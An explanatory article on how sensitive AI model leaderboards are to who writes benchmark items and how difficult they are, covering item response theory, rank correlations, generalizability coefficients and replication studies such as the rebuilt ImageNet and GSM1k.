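# How sensitive AI model rankings are to who wrote the evaluation items and how difficult they were

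## What a model ranking is and how its items are made

A model ranking lists AI models in order of how well they did on the same evaluation. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers cite rankings when they release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and policymakers use them as evidence of what AI can do.

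People write a benchmark's questions and decide how hard they should be. Different writers, or the same writers told to make the questions harder, would have produced a different benchmark and possibly a different top-ranked model. How much the ranking depends on these choices is an empirical question. The vocabulary for answering it comes mostly from educational testing, where researchers have studied exam questions for decades.

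### From answers to an order

An item is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They arranged the results in grids with a row for each model and a column for each item, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Here is a small invented example.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
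|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A model's score is the share of 1s in its row, and sorting the models by score gives the order A, B, C, D. Items 1 and 5 don't affect that order because all four models pass item 1 and fail item 5.

Now suppose someone else had written item 4, and models A and C solve the replacement while B and D fail it. The new item is as hard as the old one, since two of the four models fail each. But B drops to 40% and C rises to 60%, so they trade places. If the benchmark's makers instead replace item 1 with a question that no model can solve, every score falls by 20 points and the order stays the same. The same arithmetic applies to real benchmarks, but they have hundreds or thousands of items, so a single replacement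 rarely matters this much.

Filling in the grid requires grading each model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% graded at least some answers by exact match with a reference answer, 17.1% used another language model for some of the grading, and 13.0% used human raters for some of it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most published rankings don't show how easily two adjacent models might swap places.

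Some rankings have no reference answers at all. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now known simply as Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and Arena counts only votes cast before that point. Turning votes into an order takes a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies to Arena's data. It gives each AI model a strength θ, chosen to fit the votes, such that:

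P(a beats b) = exp(θa) / (exp(θa) + exp(θb))

Two models of equal strength (θ) each win half of their decisive votes, and a model whose θ is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73%. The ranking orders the models by strength. Every visitor's prompt counts as an item here, even if only one pair of models ever answers it.

Safety rankings often rest on red teaming, in which people or AI models attack a system with prompts meant to draw out behaviour its makers do not want. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that, according to a judge, produced such behaviour.

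### Who writes the items

An item author is the person, group or AI model that wrote an item. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks contained items that the benchmark's own creators wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. These shares overlap because only about a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. Borrowed items still reflect their original authors' choices. For example, the American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a benchmark built from AIME problems is a weak test of how well models handle larger numbers.

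Experts write the items when the subject requires specialist knowledge. For the question set in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a domain expert wrote the multiple-choice items for each test environment. Two other experts then checked the items against a rubric and sent back those that did not meet it.

For tasks that need less specialised knowledge, benchmark makers can use crowdworkers (people recruited online for short pieces of work) or other annotators, who write to a brief that can directly set the difficulty. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 items, 800 adapted from existing sets and 200 newly written by annotators. The annotators' instructions asked for realistic tasks, such as interpreting a workplace policy or planning under constraints, and the researchers wanted these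 new items to be "hard but fair".

Visitors to a site like Arena ask whatever they like. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, warns that the mix of easy and hard prompts users submit can bias the resulting ranking.

AI models can now do nearly all of the item writing. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, built a system of AI agents that takes a request in ordinary language, finds suitable existing datasets, turns them into new items, and reviews those items. Running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, it produced 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. After the researchers test a model on the first version of a benchmark, an agent can also look for possible explanations of the model's mistakes and draft guidance for another round of items. Those later items are partly based on that model's weaknesses, which matters if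 other models then take the same test.

Many benchmarks use both people and models to make their items. Ten graduate students in political theory wrote the questions for *ABench* (2026), which tests the values that models express. A language model scored each question from 1 to 3 for relevance and for how ingenious its trap was, and three more graduate students reviewed the results.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The organisers collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts, offering a prize pool of $500,000. They first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, which then went to human reviewers. The organisers acknowledge that models' low scores on the finished exam were partly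 by design.

The choice of author affects an item when someone drafts it, and again when someone else rewrites it or corrects its reference answer. Difficulty can be set at more stages, through the instructions given to writers, the exam that a benchmark borrows from, a filter that discards whatever a model can answer, or the decision to run only some of the items. Changing the authors usually changes the difficulty too, so it is hard to tell which of the two moved a ranking.

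### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty is the share of a stated group of models (or people) that fails it. In the grid above, item 1 has a difficulty of 0%, items 2 to 4 have 50%, and item 5 has 100%. Testing specialists often report the share that passes and call that "difficulty", so a high figure in a research paper may mean an easy item.

Discrimination is how well success on an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A common measure, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses, is the correlation between the results on one item and the models' scores on all the others. In the grid, item 2 has a discrimination of 0.71. The two models that pass it average 2.5 correct answers on the other four items, and the two that fail it average 1.5. Item 3 has a discrimination of zero because the models that pass it do no better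 on the other items than the models that fail it. An item's discrimination also depends partly on which other items are in the test. With the other author's version of item 4, item 3's discrimination rises to 0.71 and item 2's falls to zero, although neither item has changed.

The same paper measured the discrimination of 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, using the answers of 66 models. One question reached 0.84. Two others were near zero or negative, and some models with high overall scores did worse on them than weaker models did. Such a result can be a sign of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Very easy items are also uninformative. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark of 871 items, every model answered the same 40 items correctly, so there was no variation from which to calculate their discrimination.

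Both figures describe an item relative to the group that took it. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder successor to MMLU, but the item-level data paper found that a substantial share of its items were easy for 72 models released after June 2024. The paper also cautions against comparing the difficulty figures for the two exams, because different models took them. Within a single generation of models, the figures depend less on which models are included. Estimates for MMLU-Pro stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time. Figures for tests taken by people also depend on the group. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that the average discrimination of English reading questions falls from 0.414 at intermediate level to 0.239 at the most advanced level, though both the questions and the students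 differ between levels.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates these properties together with each test-taker's ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the two standard versions in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. In the simpler version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The other version multiplies this difference by the item's discrimination. In both, the AI model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly, so neither version can represent an author whose questions happen to suit one particular model.

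Estimates of this kind suggest that the choice of who writes the items also affects how difficult they are. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimated item difficulty from 29 models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The median engineering item had a difficulty of 1.65, compared with roughly 0.10 for computer science and for the humanities and social sciences. The exam would probably have been harder if more of its contributors had been engineers.

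An item can also look hard because it is flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 text-only physics questions from the same exam. Of the 98 rejected ones, it attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader, and 8 to the model.

### Comparing two orders

A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, on a scale from -1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). The most common version in this field is Kendall's tau. To calculate it without ties, take every possible pair of models and check whether both orderings put the same one ahead. Then:

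tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The original grid gave the order A, B, C, D, and the version with the replacement item gave A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs, and the two orderings differ only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, the main alternative, is calculated from the differences between each model's two ranks and is 0.8 for the same orderings. A tau from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

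Tau counts every pair of models equally, wherever the pair falls in the list. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so if only the best two trade places, tau is still 0.998, the same as if only the worst two had. A tau that close to 1 can therefore hide a change in which model ranks first, the only change that matters to a buyer who just wants the best model.

### Scores, orders and close comparisons

Calling a ranking "sensitive" to its items can mean that changing the items changes the models' scores, changes their overall order, or makes two models with close scores swap places. A ranking is often sensitive in one of these senses but not another, even within one experiment.

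*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 models on 15 benchmarks, first with all the items and then with about 35% of them. In mathematics, the leading model's score rose from 63.5% to 97.1%, but the order barely changed, with a tau of 0.96 and the same seven models in the top seven places. In the benchmarks for knowledge and understanding, tau was 0.85 and Qwen3-32B replaced Qwen2.5-72B in first place. Qwen2.5-72B had led by 62.0% to 61.9% on the full sets but trailed by 81.3% to 85.7% on the selected items. The researchers favoured items on which the larger models in a family beat the smaller ones, so items selected in other ways may not reproduce the full ranking as closely.

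Scores can shift even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Visitors became harder to please. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But visitors still preferred the same models. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

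Comparisons are most fragile when two models nearly tie, meaning their scores differ by about one percentage point or less. Luo and colleagues give an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where OpenBuddy scored 64.97% and Smaug scored 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects. Smaug would have ranked higher on a benchmark with somewhat more deduction items and fewer adjective items, even if each kind of item stayed equally difficult.

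Models with nearly tied scores can also trade places when the items stay the same. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, produced a stable broad order from a single run, but the largest swings between runs were about as big as the gaps between neighbouring models. If two models trade places when different people write the items, researchers first need to know how often the same thing would have happened on a rerun with the original items.

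## When authorship and difficulty can change a ranking, in theory

Each result in a benchmark's grid depends on the model, on the item, and on how the two combine. Statisticians write this as a sum:

result = overall average + model effect + item effect + model-by-item interaction

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the average model, and the item effect is how much easier or harder an item is than the average item. The interaction covers everything else, such as when a weak model passes an item that stronger models fail.

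When two models answer the same items, the item effects are the same in both scores, so the gap between the models depends only on their model effects and average interactions. Making an item harder by the same amount for every model therefore lowers all the scores equally and changes no rank, as when an unsolvable item replaced item 1 in the earlier grid. Replacing item 4 did change ranks, because it changed the interactions.

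The item effects cancel only if the models answer the same items. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) spells out this condition for leaderboards of AI agents, which are models that use software and other tools to carry out tasks. Agents are expensive to run, so these leaderboards often include models that attempted fewer tasks than others. A model that skipped the hardest tasks would have a higher raw score for that reason alone.

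### Response curves

The simpler version of item response theory, known as the Rasch model, expresses the same idea in probabilities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Difficulty here is a point on the same scale as ability, not the share of models that fail the item. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The table shows the chances of a correct answer for two invented models, a stronger one with ability 1 and a weaker one with ability 0.

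| Item difficulty | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| −2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

A model's chance of success falls as items get harder, and *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) calls the plot of this relationship an agent characteristic curve. Under the Rasch model, all these curves have the same shape and a stronger model's curve lies further to the right, so the curves never cross. The stronger model therefore has the higher expected score on any mix of easy and hard items, although luck can still reverse the order of two models on a particular test.

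In the version that includes discrimination, items differ in how sharply they separate the same two models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. On that item, a model half a point below the item's difficulty has a 23% chance of success, and one half a point above it has a 77% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 56%.

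Suppose two items have these discriminations and the same difficulty. The item with the higher discrimination is harder for models whose ability is below that difficulty and easier for models above it. The more able model still has the better chance on both items, so a ranking is at risk when the models' curves cross rather than when the items' curves do.

### Changing the mix of easy and hard items

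In an invented example, model A correctly answers 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B answers 88% and 40%, so their curves cross. If the curves were parallel, A's lead on the easy items would imply that B answers only about 14% of the hard ones.

A's score is 95 − 65h and B's is 88 − 48h, where h is the proportion of hard items in the benchmark.

| Share of hard items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
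|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.0% | 78.4% | A |
| 50% | 62.5% | 64.0% | B |
| 70% | 49.5% | 54.4% | B |

The two scores are equal when h is 7/17, or about 41%. Between roughly 35% and 47% hard items, A and B are within a point of each other, so which items happen to be chosen could decide the order. If A had led on both kinds of item, no mix could have put B ahead. Changing the mix can reverse the expected order of two models only if their curves cross.

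Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the general form. A model's overall score is its score at each level of difficulty, weighted by how much that level counts:

overall score = sum over difficulties of (weight of the difficulty × score at that difficulty)

Every benchmark has such weights, even if its makers never thought about them. Hernández-Orallo criticised a theoretical scheme that makes simple tasks more probable, because easy problems then dominate the score. He thought most evaluators would want hard problems to count at least as much as easy ones. But he held that the choice between a system that rarely fails easy tasks and one that excels at hard tasks depends on what the evaluator cares about. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) similarly argues that two systems with the same average are not equivalent if one fails only trivial tasks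 and the other only the hardest.

Crossings of this kind seem to occur among real models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, tested 30 models on 35,550 questions. DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.49% correctly and Qwen2-0.5B only 20.2%, but on the hard questions Qwen2-0.5B led by 5.5% to 2.4%. Lucky guesses may explain part of that lead, because both scores were close to zero and several of the datasets are multiple-choice. When the researchers gave more credit for harder questions, Qwen2-0.5B ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. The new ranking of all 30 models still had a tau of 0.85 with the ranking by plain accuracy, and many of the changes were between models with similar scores.

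METR, a research organisation, provides another case. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a late 2025 statement quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest it had published. But at an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. METR attributed this to a flatter success curve, since Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on longer tasks.

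The fitting method can also contribute to a flat curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a model may pass only 90% of a group of tasks on which the fitted curve implies 99.9%. Those few failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. The reported reversal also rests on a small difference at 80%, where five minutes separated the two models, and an imprecise estimate at 50%, where the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty.

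### Items that suit one model

Two authors can also write equally hard items that require different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) accounts for this by fitting a separate success curve for each model on each of several ability scales.

Suppose model C has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading, and model D has the reverse. Two authors write word problems with a difficulty of 1. Author 1's problems draw three-quarters on mathematics and one-quarter on reading, so the relevant ability is 1.5 for C and 0.5 for D. Author 2's problems have the opposite balance.

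| | Author 1's items | Author 2's items |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 62% | 38% |
| Model D | 38% | 62% |

The average score is 50% on both authors' items, so the two tests are equally hard, but the order of the models depends entirely on which test they take. In this author-by-model interaction, C does better on author 1's items than its general ability predicts, and D does better on author 2's. Test developers look for a related pattern called differential item functioning, in which an item is easier for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability.

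A model can rank higher because of a property of the items that their author never thought about. Luo and colleagues looked at Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles within BIG-Bench Hard. A model called BgGPT got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Most likely, each model gave the same answer every time, though the records show only whether each answer was correct. Hebrew-Gemma ranks higher, by 51.2% to 48.8%, because the set happens to contain six more "No" puzzles than "Yes" puzzles. If the author had written a few more "Yes" puzzles, the ranking would have reversed without any puzzle being harder.

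Differences in difficulty can look like an effect of authorship. Suppose models A and B take two tests, one by an author who writes 20% hard items and one by an author who writes 70%. A leads by 3.6 points on the first test and trails by 4.9 on the second, which looks like an interaction between model and author. But if A gets 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right whoever wrote them, and B's results are equally consistent, the reversal is due entirely to the different proportions of hard items. A researcher can check this by comparing the models' scores on the two authors' items at matched levels of difficulty.

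### How reliable a ranking is when authors vary

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for tests taken by people, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Applied to item authors, it gives this coefficient:

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × author) / authors + V(residual) / (authors × items per author)]

V stands for variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. V(model) is the variance of the differences between models that remain no matter who writes the items. V(model × author) is the variance of the author-by-model interactions. V(residual) combines the variance from models' interactions with individual items and the chance variation in a single run. Each item has one author, so items are "nested" within authors, and the total number of items is the number of authors times the number of items per author.

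The coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The formula omits the overall difficulty of each author's items because it affects every model's score equally.

This formula adapts published ones that cover sources of variation other than authors. Hardy and colleagues give one for scaffolds (the software that lets a model act) and another for benchmarks with items nested within them. The formula above replaces benchmarks with authors and leaves out scaffolds. *AI Cartography* (2026) likewise counts interactions between models and benchmarks as error when the aim is to rank models by their average across six benchmarks. The coefficients that researchers have measured for agent leaderboards concern scaffolds and benchmarks, so they don't estimate how much authors matter.

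For a worked example, take invented variances of 1 for models, 0.5 for the interaction between model and author, and 10 for the residual. If one author writes 500 items, the coefficient is:

G = 1 / (1 + 0.5/1 + 10/500) = 1 / 1.52 = 0.66

If five authors write 100 items each, it is:

G = 1 / (1 + 0.5/5 + 10/500) = 1 / 1.12 = 0.89

Both benchmarks have 500 items, so the residual term is 0.02 in each. The improvement comes entirely from averaging over more authors.

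| Authors | Items per author | Total items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.66 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.89 |

With a single author, the reliability of the ranking cannot exceed 0.67, however many items that author writes. Adding items shrinks the residual term towards zero, but the interaction term stays at 0.5, so reliability approaches 1/1.5. With these variances, 50 items from five authors give a more reliable ranking than any number of items from one.

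The coefficient also equals the expected correlation between the benchmark's scores and those from a second benchmark of the same design, written by different authors from the same pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.66 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.46, which means the two benchmarks put about 73% of pairs of models in the same order. At 0.89, tau is about 0.70 and they agree on the order of 85% of pairs.

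These results depend on the size of the interaction, which theory cannot determine. If its variance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, 500 items from one author would give 0.93, and splitting them among five authors would raise that only to 0.97. In that case, finding five authors might not be worth the effort.

Hardy and colleagues prove that spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks raises the coefficient whenever the gaps between models' scores differ from one benchmark to another. The proof assumes that the added benchmarks are about as informative as the existing ones. The same condition applies to authors, because adding someone who writes ambiguous questions could make a ranking worse.

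The ceiling also appears elsewhere in AI evaluation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), people rated the emojis that models produced for sentences. The same kind of formula showed that only more annotators, not more data, would make the ranking reliable. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the ceiling for benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. With one judge drawn from a pool of six current models, the coefficient for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, could not exceed 0.798. Adding an older judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate to the pool lowered the ceiling to 0.600.

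A coefficient for authors would likewise depend on who counts as a possible author. Chemistry professors would probably differ less from one another in the questions they write than a pool of professors, crowdworkers and language models would. The ranking's purpose also matters. A company that wants a model for its own employees' requests does not need to generalise to other authors, so an advantage on items written by its employees is part of what the test should measure.

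### What one author's items cannot reveal

Benchmark makers often estimate the uncertainty of a ranking by resampling. With a 500-item benchmark, for example, they draw 500 items at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models again. They do this thousands of times to see how much the ranking changes.

If one person wrote all 500 items, every resample contains only that person's items. A model that gains three points from the author's style gains about three points in every resample, so the advantage looks like ability. Resampling measures the variation between items, the residual term in the formula, but not the variation between authors.

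In the worked example, the expected correlation between the old and new scores would be 1.5/1.52, or 0.99, if the same author wrote another 500 items, but 0.66 if a different author wrote them. The corresponding values of Kendall's tau are about 0.90 and 0.46. Someone who only resampled the original items would expect the higher agreement and could not tell from the results that it would be lower with a different author.

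When one author writes all the items, no analysis of the results can separate a model's lasting ability from its advantage on that author's items, because the results determine only the sum of the two. A model with high ability and no special advantage would produce the same scores as a model with moderate ability and a large advantage. To separate ability from advantage, researchers need to give the same models items from at least two authors.

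Repeated runs help distinguish an interaction from luck. Anand collected every judgment three times because a single run cannot show whether an odd result would happen again. But rerunning one author's items, however many times, does not reveal the author's effect.

Two authors are enough to estimate the effect of authorship, but the estimate will be imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how uncertain estimates from small designs can be. It used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and its coefficient of 0.25 had a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

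### Floor and ceiling effects

Very easy and very hard items make ranks noisier even when authorship has no effect. In the Rasch example, the stronger model's expected lead was 24.5 points on items of medium difficulty but only 1.1 points on the easiest ones. On a test of 100 of the easiest items, the weaker model would finish ahead about 13% of the time and tie about 22% of the time, assuming chance affects each item independently. On 100 items of medium difficulty, it would almost never finish ahead.

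Guessing makes rankings on very hard items even less reliable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* includes a version of item response theory with an extra parameter for the chance that even a very weak model guesses correctly. With four answer options, both models in the example would score about 26% on the hardest items, and the weaker one would score higher on about 41% of 100-item tests. A researcher who gave models very hard tests from two different authors could see the ranking change between tests and mistake this noise for an effect of authorship.

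*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that an item's discrimination adds most to its information about a model when the item's difficulty is close to that model's ability. A test that separates the leading models well may therefore rank much smaller ones almost at random.

Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons of raw percentages. If one author writes very easy items and another writes middling ones, the gap between the two models is 1.1 points on the first test and 24.5 on the second. An analysis of percentages would show an interaction, even though the stronger model leads on both tests and its ability is the same. Hardy and colleagues avoid this problem by using log-odds, which give a gap of 1 on both tests in this example.

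METR's test suite had too few long tasks to show where the best models start to fail. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit fell to 2.3 times the estimate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the difficulty of the other 26 was an estimate.

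## Items and prompts written by different people

Researchers can test whether the author matters by having new people recreate the items and giving both versions to the same models. A few teams have done this for well-known benchmarks, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Public leaderboards also provide evidence, because their prompts come from many thousands of users with different interests and languages.

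### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into categories, was a leading image-recognition benchmark for much of the 2010s. Its makers chose the items rather than writing them. They collected candidate photos from sites such as Flickr, and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the ones that matched each category. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process with new workers and new Flickr photos from about the same period, keeping closely to the original instructions and task format.

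The team matched difficulty using each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it belonged to its category. They mixed original photos into the new workers' tasks, estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each category, and picked ten new photos per category to match. The 10,000 new photos had an average selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the originals, so the two sets should have been about equally easy.

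Every model did worse on them. Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order changed little, as these examples show.

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

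The top-ranked model did change, but only among models that nearly tied on both sets. The team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. Scores on the rebuilt version were 3 to 15 points lower, and again few models changed rank.

Chance could not explain drops of this size, because a sample of 10,000 photos puts a score off by about one point at most. Newer models also widened their advantage on the new photos, with each extra point on the original set corresponding to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular photos in the original test set, which should have shrunk the newer models' advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably harder, despite the matching.

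Two more test sets drawn from the same pool of candidates showed how much the selection of photos matters. The average score was 2.1 points above the original on the set made up of the ten photos with the highest selection frequency in each category. It was 3.2 points below the original on the set that accepted any photo with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and 11.8 points below on the matched set. Average scores therefore differed by almost 14 points between sets of correctly labelled photos from one source. On all three sets, though, a model's original score predicted its new score well.

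A simple model from the same paper shows how scores can fall this far without any change in the order. Like the Rasch model, it gives each AI model a skill s and each photo a difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A new test set changes μ and σ in the same way for every model, so the models' expected scores stay in the same order.

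Two hypothetical models with skills of 1.3 and 1.0 would score 82.1% and 76.0% when μ is 0 and σ is 1. If μ rises to 0.5 and σ stays the same, they would score 71.4% and 63.8%. The stronger model loses less, so the gap between them grows from 6.1 to 7.6 percentage points. The ImageNet models showed the same pattern, and an increase in difficulty alone is enough to explain it.

The new photos were harder largely because of a flaw in the matching. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the flaw to having only about ten workers judge each photo. Most Flickr candidates are less clear than ImageNet photos. If seven or eight of ten workers accept a Flickr candidate, it is therefore likely to be a less clear photo that scored high by chance, while an ImageNet photo with the same score is more likely to have scored low by chance. Matching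 photos on this score therefore tends to pair ImageNet photos with harder Flickr photos.

In the paper's simplified version of the problem, the "matched" set is a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. Under the paper's illustrative settings, the pool makes up 29% of the blend with ten workers per photo and 9% with 40. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photo again, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

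The same problem arises when researchers compare two authors' items at equal difficulty. If they choose items from each author that a handful of testers found equally hard, the two sets may still differ in true difficulty. A new group of testers would reveal the difference.

### Rewriting grade-school arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 many researchers suspected that its test problems had leaked into models' training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a replacement, GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without using a chatbot or paraphrasing the examples. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers were about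 as large as GSM8K's, because problems with large numbers are harder for models.

The two sets look alike to people. When 19 annotators tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference in difficulty, but two models trained only on pre-2021 data, before GSM8K existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

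The leading models of the time scored about the same on GSM8K and on the new problems in GSM1k, while others scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. GPT-4o came first on both sets, with 93.1% and 92.9%. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 82.6% to 79.7% on GSM8K but lost by 75.4% to 83.5% on GSM1k. A difference in difficulty between the sets cannot easily explain this, because Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7 points while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by 4.

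Zhang and colleagues published every model's scores, so the rankings on the two sets can be compared. Among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.83. Of the 378 pairs of these models, 31 changed order, and 11 of those had scored within a percentage point of each other on GSM8K. Eight of the 31 pairs include Math-Shepherd.

The researchers also tested every model with a different prompt, which used other worked examples and another answer format. For the same 28 models on the original GSM8K problems, tau between the two prompts is only 0.68. Changing the prompt altered the ranking more than replacing all the problems did. DeepSeek-Math, a model outside this group, rose from 18.7% to 76.0% on the same GSM8K problems when the prompt changed, because the scoring marked answers in an unexpected format as wrong.

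Leaked test problems explain only part of the fall in scores. The models whose scores fell most on GSM1k tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems, as they would if they had seen it in training, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that information about GSM8K's solutions reached it through its synthetic training data. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to decide which version of a model to release.

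GSM1k differs from GSM8K both in who wrote it and in whether developers had access to it. Access probably explains more of the changes in rank, because GSM1k's writers imitated GSM8K and people could barely tell the two sets of problems apart. But the comparison cannot measure each effect separately.

Two later studies reworded existing items instead of commissioning new ones. In one, GPT-4o rewrote the problem statements in *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark built from olympiad-style problems, and 12 models attempted both versions. The models' scores were similar on both. The largest difference, about 4 points for o1-mini, was not significant after correcting for testing 12 models, and o1-mini's rank stayed the same.

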